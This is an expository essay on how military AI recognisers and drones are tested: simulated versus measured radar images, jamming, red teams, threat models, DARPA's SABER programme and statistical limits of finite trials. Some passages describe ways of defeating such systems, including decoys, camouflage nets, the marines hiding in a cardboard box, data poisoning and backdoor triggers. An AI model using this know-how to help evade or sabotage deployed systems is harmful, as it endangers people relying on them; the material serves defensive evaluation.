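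Failure on artificially degraded images is a useful warning. A model that fails when a tenth of the tank is blacked out deserves more scrutiny before anyone uses it near smoke. Passing the test, however, shows only that the model tolerates black patches, which is weak evidence that it will cope with real smoke. Testers can check the simulation by collecting a few real images at two or three levels of severity and seeing whether the model's performance on them matches the simulated curve.

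### Simulated and measured radar images

Some teams go further and simulate the entire image from a computer model of the vehicle. A machine learning model may pass a simulated test and then fail on measured data. Most available studies are about training on simulated data, but they also indicate how misleading a simulated test can be.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 models on simulated images of military vehicles. The images came from US Air Force research that paired measured pictures of vehicles with careful simulations of them. The models averaged 94 percent accuracy on simulated images and 79 percent on their measured counterparts. A tester who had only the simulations would have expected about one error in 17 images, but the models made about one in five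 on the measured images. The 79 percent slightly overstates their accuracy because the team had used some of the measured images to tune the training.

The simulations in that collection match the real vehicles unusually well, and the images cover only a limited range of directions. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) note in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* that an earlier team trained on simulations and reached almost 95 percent accuracy on the measured images, but only 66 percent in a slightly less favourable set-up.

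A study funded by the French defence ministry tested how much the choice of simulator matters. The researchers took vehicle models from the internet and fed the same ones to two simulators. MOCEM looks for shapes known to reflect strongly, such as two plates meeting at a right angle, while Salsa traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle. They trained the same kind of network on each set of images and tested it on measured MSTAR images. The network scored 80.6 percent when trained on MOCEM's images, 86.4 percent when trained on Salsa's, and 87.9 percent when trained on both. The choice between the two simulators alone therefore changed the score by nearly six points, although both rest on similar physics.

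The classifier labeled a fifth of the T-72 images as T-62s. If either label counts as "main battle tank", the combined score rises to 92 percent, which illustrates why errors need to be grouped by consequence.

People cannot judge by eye whether a simulation is good enough. Camus and colleagues found their simulated images hard to tell from measured ones, but the networks still lost accuracy. Rainey and colleagues added so much noise to their training images that they looked like neither the simulations nor the measurements, yet accuracy on measured images rose from 11–26 percent to 73–92 percent.

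Simulators are fast. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports generating 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. At that rate, a tester could simulate ten vehicles from 720 directions at every whole degree of depression from 15 to 60, about 331,000 images, in under three hours. This would fill the gaps in a curve like the one from ATRNet-STAR. The sensible next step is to fly the real radar at the angles where the simulated curve bends, because the simulator is least trustworthy for final scores and most useful for choosing which angles to test.

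### The same training can produce different curves

Rainey and colleagues' 50 models differed only in the random numbers that training started from. On measured images taken at about the same angle as the training data, they scored between 70 and 87 percent. On images from about 30 degrees, roughly twice as steep, they scored between 10.5 and 95.6 percent. Two models that scored 80 and 81 percent at the usual angle scored 68 and 45 percent at the steeper one.

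The steep-angle test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so each score could be off by about nine points, but that is too little to explain an 85-point range. A stress curve therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and a tester who checked a retrained version only at the usual angle might not notice that its performance at steep angles had changed.

The team also tested whether out-of-distribution detection could replace a stress test, using a method that flags an image when the model's internal summary of it lies far from those of the training images. For one model, the method flagged 92 percent of the clean simulated images, of which the model got 91 percent right. Of the four models the team examined closely, the one with the most flags at the steep angle was also the most accurate there. Among the ordinary measured images, flagged ones were harder (the best of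 the four models got 78 percent of them right, against 92 percent of the unflagged ones). The flags therefore carried some information, but they did not show whether a model could still do its job in a new condition.

### Jamming and lost links

A jammer can take an input away altogether, such as the satellite signal or the operator's commands.

American drones performed poorly under degraded and unfamiliar conditions in Alaska in 2025. Defense News' *Jammed and confused Alaska trial shows pitfalls of fielding US drones* (2025) describes how one company's drone repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and finally crashed into a hill, while another company's drone flew past its target and burned. Stockman, in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*, also watched test flights in Alaska, where a drone scanned the ground for a target it was programmed to recognise,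 dived and missed by about 80 feet. An official told Defense News that it was too early to say why the drones had underperformed.

A drone must reach the right area, recognise the target and hold it through the dive. If the chances of these are 70, 60 and 80 percent, it will hit 34 percent of the time, but testers who record only hits and misses can't tell which stage to fix. A recogniser that finds nothing may be working properly on a drone that has flown to the wrong area. Testers can separate the causes by flying with two jammers on and off in all four combinations and logging every stage. They also need more than a handful of flights, since a drone that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63 percent.

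Most commercial firms cannot get access to test ranges with the conditions their products might face in the field, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*. The first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition sent drones after stationary targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 kilometres, which would make a good stress curve for distance, but without jamming, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. The winner, which scored 99.3, trailed a fibre-optic cable that radio jamming cannot affect, but its score did not reflect this advantage. More now depends on these tests, because the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones after the second round, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

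Ukraine tests drones for resistance to jamming before it buys them. Its defence ministry and the state technology cluster Brave1 recently tested reconnaissance drones from nine manufacturers for resistance to electronic warfare, video link quality and flight time, and those that passed moved towards contracts. UNN's *Mavic alternatives tested in Ukraine* gives no scores, so outsiders cannot compare the drones or tell how strong the jamming was.

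Several firms offer satellite-free navigation. UNIAN's *Точность до 20 метров без GPS* ("Accuracy to 20 metres without GPS") relays the results of Delian Alliance Industries, whose Osiris module compares the view from the drone's camera with stored aerial pictures. The company reports more than 3,000 kilometres of test flights in Ukraine, at heights from 70 to 2,000 metres, and an average error below 20 metres without a satellite signal. That is impressive if it holds, but an average can hide rare, large errors. A module that was 5 metres out for 95 percent of the time and 300 metres out for the rest would also average just under 20. The stored pictures can also go out of date when snow falls or shells crater the ground, and the average does not show how much accuracy is lost when that happens.

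Some Ukrainian drones can hold a target during the last stretch of an attack after the radio fails. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade, in which a module costing about $70 raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, partly by following targets through shadow and tree cover. A pilot quoted in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* said a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been impossible without such guidance.

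The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The article does not give the number of attacks, and crews may have saved the new modules for clearer targets. The improvement does not necessarily conflict with Matviyuk's remark, in the article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, because tracking a vehicle that a pilot has already picked out is easier than finding a camouflaged one.

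Target locks can fail too. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Nobody outside the developer can say whether shadow, dust, a software fault or something else made it turn aside.

Experience with these systems was still limited at that time. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, though the true number may have been much higher. As more AI-guided drones fly, crews could build a stress curve from combat data by recording how much cover the target had in each attack and how far away the drone was when the link failed.

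## Red teams and data that an enemy has shaped

Natural conditions such as fog occur regardless of how well a drone sees in them, so testers can estimate how often each condition will occur, measure the drone's errors in each, and calculate a weighted average. An enemy, however, looks for the condition in which the drone fails most often and tries to create it every time.

### Average case and worst case

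Let p(c) be how often condition c occurs naturally and m(c) the share of tanks that the drone misses in it. An average-case test estimates

average miss rate = Σ p(c) · m(c),

summed over all conditions. A worst-case test looks for

worst-case miss rate = max m(c), for c in A,

where A is the set of conditions that the enemy can bring about. The second formula leaves out p(c) because the enemy, not nature, picks the condition.

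Suppose an army is choosing between two recognisers, Kestrel and Heron, and testers have measured the following, all in percent:

| Condition | Share of tanks | Missed by Kestrel | Missed by Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Shade | 25 | 8 | 16 |
| Fog | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| One type of net | 1 | 90 | 28 |
| Average | | 8 | 14 |

On average, Kestrel is clearly better. But if the enemy puts that net on every tank, Kestrel will miss 90 percent of them and Heron will miss 28 percent.

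The enemy may not have enough nets for every tank. If a share q of the tanks carry nets and the rest follow the usual mix, Kestrel will miss 8 + 82q percent and Heron 14 + 14q percent. These miss rates are equal when q is about 0.09, so the army should prefer Heron if it expects the enemy to cover more than about one tank in eleven.

Random test flights are good for estimating a system's average error but poor for finding its worst case. If one tank in 100 carries the net, testers who sample 100 tanks at random have a 37 percent chance of seeing no netted tank. To find the worst case, testers have to search for it, partly with software and partly with a red team. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites the US standards institute NIST, which defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an enemy's attack in order to improve security. *Red Teaming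 AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy.

### What an enemy can change

Decoys and camouflage change what is in the scene. Camouflage lowers recall, while decoys lower precision, which can help the enemy just as much. If there are 20 tanks among 60 decoys and a drone flags 80 percent of each, it flags 16 tanks and 48 decoys. An army that fires once at each flagged object will then waste three quarters of its munitions.

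An altered object is a real object that somebody has marked so that the model mislabels it, though a person would still recognise it. The apple with the "iPod" label was a crude example. Such markings are harder to use outdoors than in a laboratory. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited bids for a research programme on military red teams, points out that an outdoor marking has to work despite changes in viewing angle, light, weather and glare.

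False signals reach the system through its sensors or data links. A drone might receive a false satellite position, and a headquarters might receive a false report.

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so it can happen long before the battle. It is the hardest of these attacks for ordinary testing to catch. As DARPA notes, a poisoned model could do badly in one environment and still perform well on test ranges. Held-back test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so they may be corrupted too. A test set that someone else collected separately gives some protection, but only if it includes the environment the enemy targeted.

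Poisoning also complicates retraining on images from the front, because the enemy arranged some of the scenes they show.

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, argues that security work has focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places an enemy could interfere, including the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them.

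### Threat models

A worst case is meaningless without limits on A, since every recogniser will miss a tank that the enemy has parked in a garage. A threat model sets these limits by specifying what the enemy knows about the system, which parts they can reach, and how much time and money they can spend.

Suppose an enemy can paint its tanks in any of 20 camouflage patterns. One pattern makes a drone miss 90 percent of the tanks, and each of the others makes it miss 10 percent. If the enemy knows nothing about the drone and picks a pattern at random, the expected miss rate is 14 percent. If the enemy can try five patterns in battle and keep the best, it has a one-in-four chance of finding the effective one, so the expected miss rate is 30 percent. If the enemy has captured a drone, it can test all 20 patterns and reach 90 percent. A red team could accurately report any of these three figures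 for the same drone, so its report means little unless it also describes the enemy the team was imitating.

Researchers usually classify red-team tests by the team's knowledge of the model and access to it. In a white-box test, the team can read the model's parameters. In a black-box test, it can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box test falls between the two. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds "hidden-box" access, which presumably means that the team cannot even submit inputs.

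Most published attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's internals (a "white box") and fully controls its input. DARPA treats their success rates as an upper bound and considers it an open question whether attacks in the field would come close. This is reasonable for any one attack, but a real enemy might combine several. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) reports that nobody had yet combined physical, electronic and cyber attacks with attacks on the model, so the laboratory results may not be an upper bound for a combined attack.

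An enemy's access to a system also grows during a war, because some drones will come down intact behind enemy lines. If the red team imitated an enemy who knew little about the system, its tests will then no longer represent the enemy the drones actually face.

### The marines and the cardboard box

Some attacks need almost no knowledge or money. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes one, retold in Task & Purpose's article *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a detector to warn a squad when people approached. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot that carried it without being detected.

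All eight marines got past the detector. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up holding a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector had learned only from people walking, and the marines deliberately caused a covariate shift by changing how they moved or looked.

The story comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official, who told it to Scharre. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) draws on the same book, so it isn't independent confirmation. Root's account, as these articles relay it, doesn't include the detector's score on ordinary walkers, so the size of the drop is unknown. Still, eight out of eight is hard to put down to luck. If the detector had caught 31 percent of such approaches, and each approach were independent, all eight marines would have got through only about 5 percent of the time.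 (The pairs who moved together weren't independent, which weakens this somewhat.)

The marines had no access to the software, but they had spent a week with the robot and knew what it had been exposed to. The articles don't mention a human sentry. A soldier on watch would probably have noticed a box crossing open ground, so the test shows little about how well a squad and a detector would perform together.

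Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved much since then. Engineers could also have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next squad would have tried something else, and that problem remains. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) recommend treating a weakness with no known fix as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Here the class was people who don't look like those in the training data. That class was a known unknown, and the detector's failure on the cardboard box became a known defect once the trick had worked.

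### DARPA's SABER programme

According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have studied natural degradation extensively, but they have typically tested attacks with far more control than anyone would have on a battlefield. It concludes that the operational security risks of military AI remain "largely unknown". The programme is meant to build a model red team and test it on ground and air systems that could be in service within one to three years. Bastian says the Pentagon had no test range for such teams and no guidelines for certifying them.

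DARPA planned two exercises. In the first, the red team attacks a self-driving ground vehicle to lower its average speed as it crosses rough terrain to a goal. The vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). In the second, the team attacks a drone with rotors to make it fail more of its reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone will probably have only a camera and a thermal sensor.

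Speed is easy to measure, but it doesn't reveal every important failure. For example, a vehicle that mistook a soldier lying in the grass for a bush might not slow down.

Each exercise lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team receives no passwords or model parameters in advance and must gain access itself. It gets some general information, and DARPA plans to vary the amount to see how much difference access makes. The organisers will also test poisoned data pipelines, but they do not guarantee that the vehicle's developers will train on data the red team plants.

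SABER leaves out attacks that bypass the AI, such as taking direct control of the steering, which helps researchers isolate the weaknesses that AI adds. But Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is AI or ordinary software, so a vehicle that did well in SABER could still be easy to stop. SABER also leaves out generative AI, including the language models now used at headquarters.

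DARPA awarded contracts in early 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The headline is slightly misleading because DARPA had told bidders it was not interested in defence, although the red team will share its findings with the systems' developers. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a second contract, worth up to $4.7 million, for Lockheed Martin, and records 51 bids. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a third in May, worth $4 million, to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

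The BAE and Lockheed contracts began in February 2026, and the plan allowed four months of preparation. If DARPA kept to this schedule, the first exercise started in June, and three of its four experiments were over by the end of November. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results, and outsiders may never see the details, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish.

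A prospective bidder assumed in a question to DARPA that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's programme for off-road autonomy, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a demonstration in mid-October 2026 in which four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemies in Kentucky, with a human approving any shot. The testers consider the vehicles ready to deploy. If RACER is the system under test, soldiers could receive the vehicles before the red team has finished testing them.

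### What a red team's result proves

When a red team succeeds, it proves that a weakness exists and that someone with the team's knowledge, access and budget can exploit it, but not that an enemy would often succeed. Red teams should report their failed attempts too, because an attack that worked once in 50 attempts appears far less reliable than one that worked eight times out of eight.

A red team that finds nothing has shown much less than one that finds a weakness. Suppose an army thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its drone has a serious weakness. If the red team would find such a weakness 30 percent of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance only to 0.35/0.85, or 41 percent. If the team would find it 90 percent of the time, the chance drops to 0.05/0.55, or 9 percent. The army therefore needs to know how often its red team finds serious weaknesses, but it usually doesn't.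 It can estimate this by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber teams had exploited an AI component, and the AI teams did not report scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities before they attacked. Even if either kind of team found no problems, a large part of the system would remain unexamined. Majumdar and colleagues add that red teaming becomes "performative" if nobody is responsible for fixing what the team finds and checking that the fixes work.

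Defenders of red teaming can reply that an army often needs to know which of two systems is harder to break, and that repeated exercises can show this even if they can't show that either is safe. Suppose equally skilled teams with the same access get one week per attempt, and they break the old version of a drone in eight of ten attempts and the new version in three of ten. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, though two equally weak versions would differ by at least that much about 7 percent of the time. The comparison depends on measuring effort, because a system broken in three of ten week-long attempts is probably weaker than one broken in three of ten year-long attempts.

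DARPA says that its exercises will be "more than just one-off verifications", and it has a formula for effort. Its measure of red-team effectiveness is

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance when not under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, both scaled between zero and one, and the three weights θ add up to one. A higher score means a more effective red team. DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

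The team can reach that target in very different ways. Suppose the weights are equal and the first attacks slow the vehicle by 20 percent, with T and C both at 0.5. The score is then 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the target is 2.33. The red team could reach it by slowing the vehicle by 71 percent for the same time and cost, or by keeping the slowdown at 20 percent and cutting T and C to about 0.24 each. A commander would want to know which, so the three components are more useful than the score. Bastian also proposes 1/ARTE as a proxy for operational risk, but this figure falls as attacks become more effective, so a low number would mean high risk.

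A score for the ground vehicle can't be compared with one for the drone, because DARPA may change the weights between exercises and will scale time and cost separately in each. Even within an exercise, part of any rise in score may come from practice rather than the new tools, because the red team will have had nine months to get to know both the vehicle and the tools. DARPA could separate the effect of the tools from that of practice by giving the same tools to a new team for the last experiment.

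## Unlisted failures and the limits of a finite test

Testers who work through a list of conditions will find only the failures that the list leads them to. Researchers have developed several ways to search for the rest. Many of these look for errors that a model makes with high confidence, because a system that hands doubtful cases to a person will never hand over those. (Much of this research calls confident errors "unknown unknowns" and doubtful ones "known unknowns". Here those terms refer to what people have foreseen, and testers may well have foreseen the cause of a confident error.)

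### Paying people to fool the model

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost worked with a program that flagged hate speech on web pages so that advertisers could avoid it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the program correctly classifies 95 percent of hateful pages and 95 percent of harmless ones, someone checking pages at random will read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 false alarms.

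The researchers instead paid online workers up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the program. At first, workers waited, sometimes for hours, for human judges to rule on their pages. When the researchers began showing the program's classification immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, since these were easier to find, and some cheated by disputing every classification. The final version made hateful pages a separate task and paid more for mistakes the program made with greater confidence.

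The program had misclassified 27 percent of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9 percent of a sample that people checked, spread evenly across the program's confidence levels. For a second program, which looked for adult content, the error rates were more than 25 percent for submitted pages and 16 percent for the sample. These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because workers saw the program's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they tried but didn't submit aren't counted. The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had classified an offensive page as harmless with complete confidence.

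An army could pay soldiers to stage scenes in front of a parked drone, with the highest reward for a tank that the drone confidently labels "no vehicle". This would involve far more people than a red team does. But the soldiers could stage only what they could think of and build, which would exclude conditions such as deep snow during a summer test.

### Guided search through unlabelled images

An algorithm can also choose which cases people should check. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes one that starts with unlabelled cases to which a model has confidently given the same answer. The algorithm groups cases with similar features and similar confidence. It then repeatedly shows a person one case from the group with the highest score and records whether the model was wrong. A group's score is the average reward from checking it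 so far, plus a bonus if the algorithm has rarely tried it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it learned to tell them apart by colour and labelled white dogs as cats. Their search for the model's errors soon checked fewer images from a group of white cats, which the model had labelled correctly, and kept checking groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It did better than checking images at random or checking those least like the training data, even though the second method needs access to the training data and their search does not.

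The gain depends on errors being clustered. Suppose a drone has confidently labelled 10,000 frames "no tank", and 100 of them do show one. A person who checks 400 frames at random will find four of these errors on average. If 80 of the 100 are in a single group of 400 frames, say of tanks parked beside wrecks, a search that settles on that group can find most of the 80. If the 100 are scattered evenly, grouping the frames doesn't help. Lakkaraju and colleagues also point out that the recorded features must distinguish the errors from the correct labels, or no algorithm will do better than blind search. The frames must also contain such errors, and frames from peacetime exercises may not.

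Later work combined people and algorithms. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that learns simple rules approximating a model's confident predictions and challenges online workers with them. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) describes an attempt to use known errors to find undiscovered ones. A person or a large language model reads a confident error, such as a gloomy sentence that a small model labelled positive after "sad" was replaced with "dejected". They write down a likely cause, then a different cause that might produce other errors, and compose new training examples for both.

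Retraining on these examples reduced confident errors by 19 percent on average (22 percent with examples written by a language model and 16 percent with those written by people), so about four fifths of the errors remained. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so a newer one might do better.

### Grouping errors into kinds

A tester with 5,000 errors needs to know what they have in common. Early programs grouped similar errors into clusters, and a person or a captioning model then described each one. According to *HiBug2* (2025), these programs often had trouble producing coherent clusters.

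*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reverses the order by starting from descriptions. A language model proposes reasons why an object detector might fail, some from general knowledge and some from captions of the test images. A second model scores how well each object fits each description. The program keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as the fit gets closer. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars" did not, because the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars hidden by trees to judge that description.

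The researchers tested the program on groups of errors that experts had defined. Of the ten images that it ranked highest for each group, 73 percent belonged there, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2. When the program used only descriptions drawn from general knowledge, the figure was 62 percent, and when it used only descriptions drawn from the images, it was 21 percent. Much of the program's success came from causes that a language model could name without seeing any images. The program is therefore a quick way to extend a list of known unknowns, but the results are weaker evidence that it can find failures nobody would have thought of.

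The benchmark could not have provided evidence that a program can discover new kinds of failure. Before scoring, the researchers replaced every error outside the experts' groups with the correct answer, so a program would have received no credit for finding one. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may miss failures that are rare in the test data.

Two other recent methods address narrower parts of the problem. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours small groups in which nearly all the errors share a cause, since these are easier to fix. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person check whether selected examples belong to a group, which reduces the work of sorting errors by hand.

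### Searching a simulator for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for sequences of events that lead to a failure, rather than making one condition steadily worse. A learning algorithm controls everything uncertain in a simulator, such as the wind or the movements of other aircraft, and searches for the most probable way to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the algorithm a bonus if a run ends in failure and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the run was from failing. At every step the algorithm also receives log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the chosen event x. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so three events with a one-in-five chance each (1 in 125 together) score higher than a single one-in-1,000 event.

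The researchers applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received the same instruction to climb, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X's developers already knew of this problem.

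The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the algorithm for making only one of them fail. Among 27,000 simulated paths in each direction, 28 ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 39 with TCAS but not ACAS X. An army could run the same comparison after each retraining to look for failures the old model did not have.

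However, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the algorithm mainly varied how the pilots flew, so the search could not have found a failure caused by noisy sensor data. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) varies the sensor data instead. A simulated car crosses a junction while misjudging another vehicle's position and speed. A generative model produces sequences of sensor errors, the simulator tests them, and the model trains on those that came closest to causing a crash. After several rounds, the model can produce many different errors that cause crashes, whereas a search for the most likely failure may keep finding the same one.

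To check their results, the researchers also needed a sample of failures found at random. For vehicles coming from one direction, this took 707 million simulations, of which 1,028 ended in a crash. A tester who ran a million simulations would have had a 23 percent chance of seeing no crash.

Guided search needs far fewer runs than random simulation because it concentrates them where failures occur. If a failure can happen only in a situation that arises once in 1,000 runs, and then only one time in ten, random simulation will need 10,000 runs on average to produce it. By the reasoning of a proof in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), a search that steers half its runs into that situation will need only 20 on average. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another shortcut, restarting the simulation with small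 changes from near misses in runs that ended safely. Many of these restarts end in failure.

Some of the failures such searches find are real. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested a small drone's control software by injecting commands at random moments in simulated flights. They found several failures that its developers had missed and checked the results on physical drones. For example, when an operator tried to take manual control within a second of the start of take-off, the drone mishandled the command every time. Most of these faults were in ordinary software, but testers could vary the timing of a lost video link in the same way.

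Other failures come from the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it recurs in three different simulators. This rule removes many false alarms, but it may also discard a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained algorithms to steer two ships into a third ship that was trying to avoid them. Their best algorithm caused a collision in an average of about 67 of 100 traffic situations across five training runs. In one situation, this algorithm and another found no collision, but a third algorithm, which was worse overall, found one. A tester who had used only the best algorithm might have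 called that situation safe.

The preference for likely failures is also harder to justify in war. Lee and colleagues give little weight to near-collisions in which a pilot suddenly dives at another aircraft, because pilots don't normally fly like that. A hostile pilot might do so on purpose. Military testers should therefore assign probabilities only to the weather and the sensors, and allow any enemy action within the threat model.

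### What 300 clean trials can show

The 67 collisions don't mean that the ship's collision rate is 67 percent, because the other ships were trying to hit it. To estimate a failure rate, testers need trials drawn at random from the conditions of real use.

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

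(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1 percent. In other words, a system that failed more than 1 percent of the time would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300.

A failure rate of one percent may still be too high. The Pentagon planned to buy 60,000 drones, and if each flew once, that rate would allow 600 failures. In the take-off tests, Chambers and colleagues found no failures in 20 runs when the command came between five and ten seconds after the start. Their table gives the failure rate as 0 percent, but a true rate of up to 14 percent would be consistent with that result.

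The number of trials grows quickly as the target gets stricter, and a single failure raises it by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 |

The rule assumes that trials are independent. Suppose an army makes its 300 flights on ten days, and the weather each day determines whether all of that day's flights fail or none do. The army then has ten trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent.

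The 1 percent bound on the failure rate also holds only if the trials represent real use. If 10 percent of wartime flights meet a type of net that no test included, the drone might fail on all of those flights, and the bound rises to about 11 percent. An enemy who learns of the weakness will use more of these nets, which will increase the share of flights that meet them.

Testers must also notice every failure. If they notice only half, because nobody tells them about the tanks the drone missed, the bound doubles to 2 percent. Finally, the system must not change, so strictly speaking every retraining resets the count to zero.

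An enemy who has tampered with the training data can make the rule useless. The National Academies describe "backdoor" attacks, in which a model behaves normally until it sees a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a particular mark on a vehicle. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, and no number of clean trials without the right one will show how the model behaves when that trigger appears.

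*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that testers of self-driving software generally can't test only the hardest conditions and assume that the system will handle easier ones. A car may pass a critical test and fail a less critical one. For many kinds of hardware, the assumption holds and saves trials.

### Estimating what the tests have not yet shown

Testers can also use the failures they have seen to estimate the chance of meeting a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's code-breaking work in the Second World War, is

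chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ N₁ / n,

where n is the number of runs and N₁ is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. If 200 runs produced eight such types, the estimate is 8/200, or 4 percent.

This works because any of the 200 runs could have come last, and the last run would have shown a new type only if its failure appeared in no other run. That is true of eight runs. New types are probably rare once every known type has appeared many times, but if types seen only once are still common, the testers have probably not seen every type.

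Four percent is a rough figure, since with eight such types, chance could easily move it by two points or more in either direction. It also doesn't show how many types remain unseen or how bad they are. One unseen type might occur in 4 percent of runs, or 400 might each occur in 0.01 percent.

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. On the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' program produced 102 descriptions of possible error groups, while HiBug2 produced 3,666. If testers divide "smoke over the target" by colour and wind direction, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise, although the drone hasn't changed. Testers should choose the categories before they count, and separate categories only when they would call for different remedies.

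As with the 3/n rule, the runs must be independent and resemble real use. Runs from an adaptive search don't qualify, since the algorithm chose them because they were likely to fail. In war, even random runs can make the list of failure types seem more complete than it is. After eight hundred summer flights, there might be no failure type that has appeared only once, so the estimated chance of finding a new type would be zero, but the first week against an enemy with new decoys could still produce several.

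### The same model under different operational profiles

A model's overall score depends on its operational profile, the mix of conditions it meets in use. A radar recogniser discussed earlier was right 58.1 percent of the time at a depression angle of 30 degrees, 41.2 percent at 45 and 20.5 percent at 60. If 80 percent of its use is at 30 degrees and the rest is split evenly, its overall score is

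0.8 × 58.1 + 0.1 × 41.2 + 0.1 × 20.5 = 52.7 percent.
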